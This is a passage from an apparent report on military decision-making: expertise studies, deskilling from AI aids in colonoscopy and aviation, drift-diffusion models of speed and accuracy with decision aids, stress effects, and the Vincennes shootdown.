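If command experience teaches useful patterns, officers with more of it should make better decisions. Kobus, Proctor and colleagues tested this with 52 Marines, from sergeants to lieutenant colonels, in *Decision-Making in a Dynamic Environment* (2000; journal version 2001). Each Marine commanded a battalion in a laptop simulation of a command post, with a map, written messages and radio traffic over headphones. The battalion was moving at night to an assembly area before a major attack when the enemy appeared in a place that friendly forces were supposed to hold.

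The Marines had to pick the location that mattered most, which the researchers called the leverage point, and could change it as reports came in. They then wrote orders for the whole battalion. The researchers counted the time until a Marine made the final choice of leverage point as assessing the situation, and the time from then until the Marine opened the order-writing window as choosing an action. About half of the Marines began with old intelligence and no scout reports, and the rest joined later in the scenario with better information.

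The researchers split the group at 90 days of command-post experience. The less experienced Marines averaged 35 days and the others almost three years.

| | Less experienced (29) | More experienced (23) |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the situation | 7.7 minutes | 12.6 minutes |
| Choosing an action | 6.8 minutes | 3.1 minutes |
| Chose the leverage point in the published solution | 48% | 75% |
| Chose the course of action in the published solution | 48% | 87% |

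The experienced Marines spent longer working out what was happening and then chose quickly, as the recognition-primed model predicts, but they were not faster overall. The time they spent on assessment also suggests how much the "under a minute" times from the fireground interviews leave out. Experience saved the most time in turning an assessment into finished orders when information was poor, which took the experienced Marines 8.4 minutes and the others 17.7. With better information, the two groups took about the same time for this step.

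Both groups were about equally confident in their plans, with scores near the middle of the scale, though one group was right far more often. This illustrates Kahneman and Klein's warning about confidence.

The accuracy figures call for some caution because the correct answers came from *Mastering Tactics*, a book of tactical exercises. The experienced Marines may have been better at giving the answers that Marine instructors favour, which might not be the ones that would win the battle. The difference in leverage points was not statistically significant. The experienced Marines may also have differed in other ways, such as training or talent, because the study could not randomly assign three years of experience.

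Experience does not always make people take longer to assess a situation. Kobus and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, reported in *Tactical Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (St. John, Callan and colleagues, 2000), in which Marines read a fixed description of a battle and decided whether to act or wait for more information. The less experienced Marines were more likely to wait. Kobus and colleagues suggest that experts know when more information is likely to come, so they wait for it in a live situation and act when none is coming.

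The results of a cockpit simulation by Stokes, Kemper and Kite (1997) fit the recognition model less well. Expert pilots responded to emergencies faster than novices and noticed more of the relevant cues, but they also thought of more alternative actions. Novices tended to stick with their first idea, which was usually their only one, so considering a single option is not in itself a sign of expertise.

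### How people lose the skill

A decision aid that recognises situations for people may deprive them of the practice they need to do it themselves. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to find and remove growths that could become cancerous. AI systems can now mark suspicious growths on the screen as the camera passes them.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in colonoscopies in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the centres introduced AI, the doctors used it on some days but not others. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, in examinations without AI. The rate fell from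 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the system and become less focused without it. That is plausible, but other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, so the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, as would happen if those rates had been high partly by chance. The doctors also found advanced adenomas about as often as before.

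The results with AI switched on are another reason to doubt that loss of skill was the only problem. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, also lower than the 28.4% before they had any AI. A system that helps people find growths should have made up for some or all of any lost skill. It may have made up for only part of it, or the extra work or the change in patients may have lowered detection both with and without AI.

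A later study in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used an AI system. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
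|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI, but once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, they found no significant change in either group from before the AI to after it. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a small effect.

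Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. If so, a military crew would be most at risk in the first hours after a system they use every day fails. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI, perhaps because they paid it little attention, in which case they would not have come to rely on it much.

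Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, although only two ever practised with all the automatic flying aids off.

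The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks that the flight computer normally handled, such as tracking their position without a map display, remembering which step came next, and noticing failed instruments. When they flew by hand along a route stored in the computer, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude on five of 48 occasions during the arrival, by an average of 732 feet. When they had to navigate without the computer, they strayed that far on five of 32 occasions, by an average of 4,686 feet.

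Nobody had tested these pilots before they began using automation, so the experiment cannot prove that they had lost any skill. But its results match those of a 1971 study in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand–eye skills held up well, but their memory for procedures and their other mental skills got much worse.

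Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and 7% of the time when they flew by hand using only the basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more under automation tended to do worse on the mental tasks. The researchers therefore suspect pilots keep their mental skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing.

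A sensitive enough test may show that hand–eye skills fade too. *Flying the Needles* (2016) reports an experiment in which 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did.

Pilots may not notice the decline in their manual flying skills. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but their flying on all five fell below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate.

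### How far this applies to command

The colonoscopy studies are most relevant to people who search images for targets, because both jobs involve spotting a familiar object in a large amount of visual material. The pilots' trouble with navigation is more relevant to command. Stephen Casner told Inside Science, "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it," which also describes an air defence officer's situation awareness fairly well.

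The problem could be worse for commanders. The doctors in Poland and the 747 pilots had mastered their work before the studies tested them, but a young officer who always has an AI model to explain the situation may never learn to interpret it alone. A decline would also be harder to detect, because few armies could tell whether their majors judge situations better or worse than they did five years ago, while a hospital can count the adenomas its doctors find.

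Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that AI advice seriously endangers commanders' *coup d'œil*, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz's term for seeing quickly what matters in a confused situation. They argue that officers develop this skill by repeatedly making independent judgements, which AI advice tends to replace. They want officers to record their reasoning, practise challenging the machine's advice, and keep non-digital methods ready as a fallback. They did not measure whether AI advice erodes the skill, but the evidence on pilots makes their argument credible.

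How well officers keep their skill when they use a decision aid probably depends on the aid's design. Officers who use a display that gathers radar tracks still have to work out what the tracks mean, so they continue to practise recognition. If the system labels each track as hostile or friendly, they mainly practise agreeing or disagreeing with the label. They would keep more of the practice if they judged each track before seeing its label, but there may not be time for this in combat.

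### Whether training can replace experience

The main reply to this worry is that war has always been a poor way to learn to make decisions. Most officers see little combat, and what they do see gives them few decisions and unclear feedback. An article from the Marine Corps Association argues that future commanders need experience making thousands of decisions, and should make at least ten times as many each year as they do now. Exercises like the one in the Kobus study are short enough to help. Even the version with poor information took the Marines only about 25 minutes, so an officer who did one every working day would complete more than 200 in a year.

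Training can also pass on what experts have learned. Researchers identified the cues that neonatal nurses used, checked them with nurses at another hospital, and turned them into a course for new staff. A military instructor could similarly stop a scenario at each decision point, ask trainees what they noticed, and compare their answers with those of experienced officers.

AI could add to this by generating many variations on a scenario, simulating an enemy who uses deception, and including attacks that a crew might otherwise face only once in a career. Some evidence also suggests that people can learn from an aid. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those with conventional training, although the study included only six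 doctors. By contrast, the inexperienced Norwegian doctors kept no clear benefit once the AI was removed.

But simulator practice must also meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions. If the designers, or an AI model, get the enemy's behaviour wrong, trainees will receive prompt, clear feedback on patterns that don't exist. If every exercise contains an attack, crews may learn to expect one, which is dangerous when almost all real aircraft are harmless. Expert feedback has a similar limit, because trainees learn to agree with the experts, who may never have fought that enemy.

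Veterans quoted by Air Force Times disagree about how much training can do. John Spencer, a retired Army officer, argues that leaders develop sound judgement by training under stress. Jon Macaskill, a retired Navy SEAL commander, doubts that institutions can fully teach what people learn in combat, such as how quickly a situation can stop matching a leader's understanding of it. He worries that the American forces are losing this knowledge as the generation that fought after 2001 retires.

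Airlines have excellent simulators, but their pilots still lose manual flying skills. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that simulator training alone is not enough to maintain these skills, and that some pilots avoid flying by hand on real flights because they fear setting off alerts in the airline's monitoring system. An army that wants its officers to practise without their aids would have to let them be slower and make more mistakes during that practice.

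## How accuracy falls as time is cut

Even skilled people make more mistakes when they have to decide sooner on the same evidence. Psychologists call this the speed–accuracy trade-off. Researchers can use the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced to psychology in 1978, to calculate how much accuracy a person loses for each second cut from a decision, and to predict how different kinds of decision aid would change that loss.

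### Collecting evidence up to a threshold

Suppose a radar operator has to judge whether an approaching aircraft is hostile or harmless. Each look at the screen gives a hint, but some hints are misleading. In the model, the operator keeps a running total that goes up with each hint that the aircraft is hostile and down with each hint that it is harmless. When the total reaches an upper threshold, the operator answers "hostile", and when it reaches a lower one, "harmless". The outcome depends on four things:

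- The drift is the average speed at which the total moves towards the right answer. It is higher when the evidence is clearer or the person is better at reading it.
- The thresholds are the amounts of evidence the person wants before answering. A cautious person sets them further apart.
- The starting point is where the total begins. Someone who expects an attack starts closer to "hostile".
- The noise is the random part of the evidence, which sometimes carries the total to the wrong threshold.

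The time it takes to read the display and press a button comes on top.

Call the drift v, put the thresholds at +a and −a, and start the total at zero. Choose the unit of evidence so that noise alone typically moves the total by about one unit in a second. The formulas that Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, give for this model then become:

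error rate = 1 / (1 + e^(2va))

mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(va)

Here e is about 2.718, and tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as va grows.

If the two answers were equally likely to begin with, a total of x means that the odds are e^(2vx) to 1 in favour of the answer it points to. The operator stops at a, when the odds of being right are e^(2va) to 1, which gives the formula for the error rate. The total ends at +a when the operator is right and at −a when the operator is wrong, so on average it moves a × tanh(va) towards the right answer. Dividing this distance by the average speed, v, gives the formula for the average time.

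With a drift of 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Threshold (a) | Wrong answers | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 7.71 seconds |
| 3 | 5% | 5.43 seconds |
| 2 | 12% | 3.05 seconds |
| 1 | 27% | 0.92 seconds |
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.24 seconds |

The first cuts in time reduce accuracy only slightly. Going from 7.71 seconds to 5.43 adds about three percentage points of error, while going from 3.05 to 0.92, a slightly smaller cut, adds 15. So an organisation that has sped up its decisions once without much harm can't assume that the next cut will be as harmless.

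Individual decisions vary a lot around these average times. With the threshold at 2, the average decision takes about three seconds, but about one in six would still be unfinished after five. Someone who must always answer within five seconds therefore has to set a lower threshold than the average suggests, or accept less evidence as the deadline approaches.

### How two kinds of aid change the trade-off

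A hurried operator with a drift of 0.5 and thresholds at 1 would be wrong 27% of the time. If a less cluttered display doubled the drift to 1 and the operator kept the same thresholds, errors would fall to 12% and the mean time would fall from 0.92 seconds to 0.76. Without the display, the operator would need 3.05 seconds on average to be that accurate.

This is the clearest case of an aid speeding up judgement without reducing accuracy, but the calculation leaves out the time it takes to read the display. If the new display took half a second longer to read, the operator would be slower than before, though still much faster than an unaided operator who made as few mistakes.

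Now suppose that the aid recommends an answer instead, and that the operator trusts it enough to start the total 0.5 closer to that answer. Assume for now that the aid's mistakes are independent of the operator's own evidence. If the total starts at x, counted as positive when it is on the side of the right answer, Srivastava and colleagues' formula becomes:

error rate = (e^(−2vx) − e^(−2va)) / (e^(2va) − e^(−2va))

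So x is 0.5 when the aid is right and −0.5 when it is wrong. The table compares the hurried operator with a patient one whose thresholds are at 2.

| | Patient operator (a = 2) | Hurried operator (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without the aid | 12% | 27% |
| Errors when the aid is right | 6% | 10% |
| Errors when the aid is wrong | 21% | 54% |
| Errors overall if the aid is right 62% of the time | 12% | 27% |
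| Mean time without the aid | 3.05 seconds | 0.92 seconds |
| Mean time with that aid | 2.80 seconds | 0.68 seconds |

When the aid is wrong, an operator in a hurry does worse than chance, while one with more time usually gathers enough evidence to overcome the initial bias toward the wrong answer. The same advice is therefore more dangerous when time is short, even if the hurried operator trusts it no more than the other does.

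If the aid is right 62% of the time, the head start shortens the hurried operator's decision time by about a quarter without reducing accuracy. With a drift of 0.5, a head start of 0.5 corresponds to odds of e^0.5 to 1, or about 1.65 to 1, which is a 62% chance of being right. The operator is therefore giving the advice the correct weight, and takes the whole benefit as speed. The operator could instead use the time saved to collect more evidence. Raising the thresholds to about 1.14 would bring the mean time back to 0.92 seconds and cut errors to 24%.

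Trusting the aid more than it deserves reduces accuracy. If the hurried operator gave the same aid a head start of 0.8, the mean time would fall to about a third of a second, but errors would rise to 32%. The operator might well like this aid, because the time saved is obvious and the extra mistakes may not be noticed until later.

Too little trust in an aid also causes errors. When the aid is right 90% of the time, a head start of 0.5 leaves the hurried operator wrong 15% of the time. Accepting every recommendation at once would reduce that to 10%. This is a strong reason to follow a very good aid when time is short, but only if it is known to be that accurate on this kind of case, in these conditions.

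Assuming that the aid and the operator make mistakes independently overstates the aid's benefit. An aid that reads the same radar as the operator will tend to be wrong when the radar picture is poor, and the operator's own evidence is weak then too. If the drift were only 0.25 on the cases the aid got wrong, the hurried operator would be wrong on 65% of them instead of 54%.

The head start is also a simplification. It fits an experiment on medical images, reviewed in *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild* (Boag, Strickland and colleagues, 2022), in which people shifted towards the answer suggested by a cue that was right 65% of the time. But *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) found that people judging X-rays wanted more evidence before answering when they thought the advice came from an AI rather than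 a human. And in the air traffic experiments described in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026), advice changed how fast evidence built up, mainly by slowing it for the answer the aid had rejected.

The effect of a head start fades as evidence comes in, but a change in drift lasts for the whole decision. If wrong advice halved the drift, the patient operator's error rate would rise from 12% to 27%, and the hurried operator's from 27% to 38%. Taking more time would then protect less against bad advice than the head-start table suggests.

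### How people adapt to a deadline

People seem to lower their thresholds when time is short. Boag and colleagues report that this happened in every study in their review that increased time pressure, whether by tightening the deadline, giving people more items to judge in the same time or telling them to put speed first.

In one task, participants watched a drone's view of five shipping lanes, partly hidden by cloud, and classified passing ships by the equipment on their decks. Under tighter deadlines they put more effort into the task, partly by taking attention away from a second task. They processed information faster overall, but the evidence for the right answer became harder to tell apart from the evidence for the wrong one, so they still made more mistakes. In air traffic tasks, people under time pressure were more inclined to report that two aircraft would come too close, so they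 missed fewer dangerous pairs but raised more false alarms.

When a choice involves comparing several options on several features, people can also change how they choose. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson (1988) gave people choices between gambles and recorded which information they looked at. With 25 seconds per choice, people mainly worked faster and became a little more selective. With 15 seconds, they also concentrated on the most important information and switched to simpler strategies, such as comparing all the gambles on one feature instead of evaluating each gamble in full.

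The invented ratings for the apartment fire show that such a switch can reduce the number of judgements but can also lead to a lower-scoring choice. A commander using the full method would make twelve judgements and choose hoses from above, which score 7.7. A commander who skipped the weights and added up the ratings would make nine judgements and still choose the hoses. One who considered only the occupants' lives would need three ratings but would choose the room-by-room search, which scores 6.1 under the full method.

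A simple strategy may still be the best choice under a deadline. In computer simulations, Payne, Bettman and Johnson found that several simple rules were more accurate than the full method when there was too little time to finish it. A commander who runs out of time after thoroughly rating only one option has nothing to compare it with, but rating every option on the most important feature would at least have given a sensible answer.

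This may explain why training in the full method helps so little under time pressure. Klein and colleagues cite an experiment by Dan Zakay and Stuart Wooler (1984) in which 60 people made buying decisions before and after training in the standard model of choice. The training improved their decisions when they had enough time. Under time pressure, their decisions were worse and the training didn't help. Klein and colleagues report a similar pattern from a 1978 study by Rouse, and two experiments by Howell (1984) in which time pressure made it harder for people to apply even their own decision rules.

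Zakay and Wooler's result is good evidence against teaching officers to weigh options and then giving them no time to do it. It is weaker evidence about training in general, because practice at a particular job can teach people which cues matter and so raise the drift rate. In a medical imaging study that Boag and colleagues review, experts extracted information from the images more efficiently than novices did. Such skill should improve both speed and accuracy, as a clearer display does.

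Occasionally, a deadline improves decisions. *Time-pressure effects on performance in a base-rate task* (2004) describes experiments in which people learned to predict which of two outcomes would follow a cue. In one comparison, time pressure led people to predict the more likely outcome more often, which made them more accurate. If an outcome happens 70% of the time, someone who always predicts it will be right 70% of the time, while someone who predicts it at random 70% of the time will be right only 58% of the time. A deadline can help when people would otherwise use the extra time to try to beat a simple rule that works.

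### Why fast chess moves are often good

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided how much time people had, whereas chess players mostly decide for themselves how to spend the time on their clock. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, analysed 80,359 moves from 1,592 games between players of about grandmaster strength. They left out each player's first 15 moves, which players often know by heart, and compared the rest with the choices of Stockfish, a program much stronger than any human.

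The players took an average of 2.7 minutes per move and found the program's best move 56.5% of the time. Their chance of finding it was 2.3 percentage points lower for each extra minute they spent on a move.

Players' slower moves were probably worse on average because they came in harder positions, which would be consistent with the speed–accuracy trade-off. Players took longer when a position was complex and when the best move was only slightly better than the second best. The drift-diffusion model produces the same pattern if the drift varies from case to case. With thresholds at 1, an operator decides easy cases (a drift of 1) in 0.76 seconds with 12% errors, and hard ones (a drift of 0.5) in 0.92 seconds with 27% errors. The operator's slower decisions are worse on average, but hurrying would still increase the errors on both kinds of case.

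After Sunde and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of the position and the time left on the clock, each extra minute of thought was still associated with a fall of 1.6 points. This does not show that thinking longer made the moves worse, because the researchers measured difficulty by how hard the program had to work and how it rated the moves, and a position that is easy for a computer may be hard for a person. A player who is still thinking after ten minutes has probably seen a problem that these measures miss.

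The players also did worse when they were short of time. They receive extra time at move 40, so many are running low just before it. From move 30 to move 39 they spent about 1.3 minutes less on each move. Sunde and colleagues compared moves of similar difficulty that had taken equally long, and found that players were 4.3 percentage points less likely to find the best move in this stretch than at other stages of the game. Less thinking time cannot explain that difference, and the researchers suggest that emotional stress or mental load might. Without adjusting for difficulty and time, the difference was only about one percentage point, so the estimate depends heavily on how well they measured difficulty.

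Military records could easily mislead in the same way, because the decisions that took commanders longest were probably harder. An army that found its commanders' fastest decisions had turned out best might conclude that it should speed up the slow ones, but a tighter deadline could make those worse. To measure the effect of time, the army would have to give similar problems to similar commanders with different amounts of time. Sunde and colleagues cite chess research of this kind, including a 2003 study by Chabris and Hearst in which grandmasters did better when they had more time to think.

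### What extra options cost

In 1952 the British psychologist William Hick measured how long people took to press the right key when one of up to ten lamps came on. Each additional lamp slowed them down, but by less than the one before. The relationship, now known as Hick's law, is:

response time = b × log₂(n + 1)

Here n is the number of equally likely lamps and b is a constant for the person and the task. Going from one lamp to three adds b to the response time, and so does going from three to seven.

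Ray Hyman showed in 1953 that people respond faster to a signal they think is likely, even when many others are possible. This fits what experienced commanders report. An officer may know dozens of responses to a fire, but recognising the kind of fire makes one much more likely, so the others should add little delay.

Hick's law, in which response time rises with the logarithm of the number of options, applies to practised responses where each signal has one correct key. It is a poor guide to choosing between plans, because a person who compares plans has to evaluate each one, so the time rises roughly in proportion to the number of plans. A decision aid that offers a hurried commander seven plans instead of three may therefore add far more time to the decision than Hick's law predicts.

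Chess gives some idea of how extra options affect decisions in a more realistic task. In Sunde and colleagues' data, players with ten more legal moves available thought for about 27 seconds longer and were 3.6 percentage points less likely to find the best move. The number of legal moves is only a rough measure of how many a player seriously considers. Positions with many legal moves may also be harder in other ways, so the extra options may not explain the whole difference.

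### From seconds to minutes

Researchers developed the drift-diffusion model for choices that take a second or two, but a staff officer may spend 20 minutes on one problem. Boag and colleagues report that models of this type closely fitted decisions averaging 2 to 10 seconds in the studies they reviewed. That range includes some of the quickest judgements in an operations room, but not most command decisions.

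The standard model describes only a single, uninterrupted decision. *An expert guide to planning experimental tasks for evidence accumulation modelling*, by Boag, Innes and colleagues, lists its main assumptions: each decision ends in one response, the strength of the evidence stays the same throughout, and the person sets the thresholds before the evidence appears. The Marines in the Kobus study, by contrast, could revise their choice as reports came in. The model also cannot represent an answer that nobody has thought of yet, such as the ladder belt in the overpass rescue.

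Research on road traffic shows that changing evidence complicates even decisions that take seconds. A driver waiting to turn across a road, for example, watches a gap shrink as another car approaches. In *Knowing When to Move*, Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 publications that apply these models to drivers and pedestrians. Several comparisons found that people's timing fits a gradual build-up of evidence better than a fixed delay or a reaction to what they see at one instant. But other kinds of model sometimes fit equally well, and most of the publications did not test their models on new data.

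When a driver has to respond to another car, it is often unclear when the decision starts, because the driver can see the car long before having to act. Bontje and colleagues point out that different ways of defining the start can lead to different conclusions about how people decide. The start of a fire officer's decision is also unclear, because the officer begins to size up the fire on the way there.

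The traffic research also gives mixed support to the idea that people accept less evidence as time runs out. One comparison of models of drivers turning left across traffic found that response times could be explained only if the threshold, the amount of evidence needed to decide, fell over time. In research on overtaking, one team at first used only falling thresholds, then found that fixed ones explained the same drivers' behavior about as well. Two other publications found that people needed the least evidence when the time available was intermediate, a pattern that thresholds that only fall as time runs out cannot produce.

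The error rates and times in the worked example therefore cannot be used to predict how a staff with 20 minutes will perform. The calculation of how much to trust advice applies more generally, because it depends on odds. If a commander's own evidence favours one plan by three to one, and independent advice from a source that is right two times in three favours the other, the odds still favour the commander's plan by three to two, however long the decision takes.

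The smooth relationship between time and accuracy is less likely to carry over. In the model, evidence arrives continuously, so each extra second improves accuracy a little. A commander may learn nothing for ten minutes and then receive a scout's report that settles the question. Cutting the time from nine minutes to five might then barely reduce accuracy, while cutting it from eleven to nine would mean deciding without the report.

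## What stress does to attention and judgement

In the speed–accuracy calculations, a hurried person interprets evidence as well as a calm one but takes in less of it. Stress could do further harm by changing what people notice, how much they can keep in mind and which actions occur to them. Stress and short deadlines usually occur together in combat, so the most useful experiments separate the two by putting people under stress without limiting their time.

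### Four ways stress might impair a decision

In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed that emotionally aroused people use fewer cues and drop those at the edge of a task before the central ones. In a typical test, people follow a moving target while watching for lights at the edge of their vision. Under stress they keep up with the target but miss more lights. Using fewer cues can help at first, because the ones people lose are mostly distractions, but it does harm once they lose cues that matter, such as the odd quiet in the house with the basement fire.

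Stressed people may also look for less information. According to a summary from the University of Basel, Szymon Wichary, Jörg Rieskamp and a colleague found signs of this when they put people under emotional stress and had them draw conclusions from uncertain cues. They left open whether searching less made the decisions worse, since people can sometimes decide well on little information.

Stress can also make people choose too soon. In 1987 Giora Keinan gave 101 students multiple-choice problems on a computer, with no time limit, and threatened some of them with electric shocks. The threatened students were more likely to answer before they had looked at every option, and they scanned the options in a less orderly way. Whether they could control the threat made no difference. How students scanned the options was also related to whether they answered correctly.

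This is good evidence that stress alone can make people hasty. But Keinan's problems were best solved by comparing all the options, which experienced commanders rarely do. For them, the equivalent mistake would be to decide too early what kind of situation they are facing.

Stress may also reduce working memory, the small amount of information people can hold in mind while using it. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, describe how heavily a naval officer's job relies on working memory. To notice that an aircraft is descending fast, the officer has to remember that it was at 14,000 feet a minute ago, see that it is now at 10,000, and subtract. The officer may have to do this for three or four aircraft a minute.

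People under stress may fall back on familiar responses. Shanteau and Dino, in *Environmental Stressor Effects on Creativity and Decision Making*, point out that this would hinder creative thinking. The officer at the overpass rescue, for example, had to give up both usual methods before thinking of the ladder belt.

Grant Shields, Matthew Sazma and Andrew Yonelinas pooled 51 laboratory studies of acute stress in a 2016 meta-analysis. Stress lowered working memory by about 0.2 standard deviations and flexibility, the ability to switch between tasks or rules, by about 0.3. The average stressed person therefore scores at about the 42nd percentile of unstressed people on working memory and the 38th on flexibility. Effects this small would rarely change a single judgement, but they could matter to a crew that relies on memory hundreds of times in one watch.

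Klein doubts that these changes are harmful. He argues that the simpler strategies people use under stress are still rational and make good use of experience, and that stress can sometimes improve decisions. This seems right when the familiar response suits the situation. A fire officer at an ordinary house fire loses little by attending to the main cues and doing the usual thing. These strategies become dangerous when an unfamiliar situation looks like a familiar one, because a stressed person is less likely to notice the difference.

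### What is wrong with the inverted-U curve

A popular summary of this research is a curve shaped like an upside-down U, in which performance rises with stress up to a moderate level and then falls. People usually trace it to a 1908 experiment by Robert Yerkes and John Dodson, who taught mice to choose the right one of two boxes by giving them electric shocks for mistakes. The experiment measured how quickly mice form a habit, and it produced the curve only when the boxes were hard to tell apart, where the mice learned fastest with a medium shock. When the boxes were easy to tell apart, stronger shocks made them learn faster.

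The curve is also too flexible to be of much use. Unless researchers measure stress separately and say in advance where the peak will be, they can fit the curve to any result, because they can attribute a crew's poor performance to either too little stress or too much. Easterbrook's proposal is better because it predicts which cues people will stop using first.

In *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress*, Tait (1986) tested a related theory by the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who held that people process information most carefully under moderate stress. Executives at 263 manufacturing companies, most of which had recently opened or expanded plants, filled in questionnaires. Of four measures of care, only the number of alternatives considered had a curved relationship with stress, and it was too weak to be statistically significant. Two others rose steadily with stress.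 That could mean that stress makes executives more careful, or that careful decisions are stressful to make, and it is impossible to tell which from a survey.

### The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that seven minutes and eight seconds passed between the first radar detection and the missile's impact. The captain, Will Rogers, knew of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds before deciding to fire.

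The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats. One of its guns had jammed, and the ship was turning sharply to keep the other pointed at the boats. Equipment fell over in the operations room and the large displays flickered.

Soon after the airliner took off, a sailor picked up an identification code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, which is also a military airfield. The sailor had selected the airliner on the screen, but the device that reads the codes does not automatically follow a moving aircraft, so it was still pointing at the airfield. The crew then labelled the airliner an F-14. One officer stood up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement.

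The aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings. Rogers had planned to fire when it was 20 miles away but held off, partly because it was not emitting any radar signals. When the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, the sailor who coordinated information about aircraft began to report that it was descending. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds later.

| | What the ship's system recorded | What crew members reported |
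|---|---|---|
| Identification code | Civilian | Military, linked to F-14s |
| Altitude at about the time of firing | 12,950 feet and climbing | 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Route | Inside the airliners' corridor, about three miles from its centre line | Turning off the route to attack |

These errors soon reached the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Admiral William Crowe, the most senior US military officer, at first said the aircraft was diving, was flying at more than 500 miles an hour and was outside its normal corridor.

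Fogarty's inquiry concluded that stress, fixation on one task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. It attributed the report of a descent to "scenario fulfillment", in which the sailor who made the report, once convinced that the aircraft was an F-14, unconsciously made the readings fit an attack. The air defence officer had a console directly in front of them that would have shown the aircraft climbing, but passed the reports to the captain without checking it. The officer later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

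The inquiry had little direct evidence of stress. Nobody measured it at the time, and the Navy's medical team arrived after the hearings had closed. The team thought it "highly implausible" that five or more people at separate displays would misperceive the data in the same way, according to Rogers's later published account, which *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) quotes. Five psychologists who testified to Congress blamed stress combined with complex technology, but they relied on the official report and its endorsements.

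Crowe noted that the five may not have reached their conclusions independently, which would help explain why they agreed. The first sailor was announcing the descent over a shared voice circuit. Memory may have added to the confusion. The inquiry found that one supervisor's figure of 7,800 feet matched the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, when it was falling into the sea. The inquiry also allowed that someone may simply have confused the aircraft's altitude with its range, which really was decreasing.

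Klein objects that an explanation based on expectation "explains too much". A blog post, *"Expectancy bias" in the USS Vincennes shootdown* (2007), summarises the argument from his book *Sources of Power*. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft. More than 80% turned out to be Iranian military aircraft, and only 1.3% were airliners. If the Vincennes had held fire and an F-14 had attacked it, people could have blamed expectation for that too. Something similar had happened the year before, when the frigate USS Stark did not fire on an Iraqi jet that its captain thought was harmless, and the jet hit the ship with two missiles.

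This objection is fair against anyone who works out what a crew expected only after seeing what went wrong. But the crew of the Vincennes had labelled the aircraft an F-14 several minutes before the false reports of a descent, and their errors mostly made it look more like an attacker, as the theory predicts. Klein's figures also show how many of the challenged aircraft were military, but the captain needed to know how likely this one was to attack.

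Klein puts more blame on the displays. The consoles showed altitude as a number in a small panel to one side, with no sign of whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to remember earlier readings. The captain's large screens could not show altitude. The display design helps explain how someone could get the direction wrong, but not why anyone would report 7,800 feet when the console showed more than 12,000.

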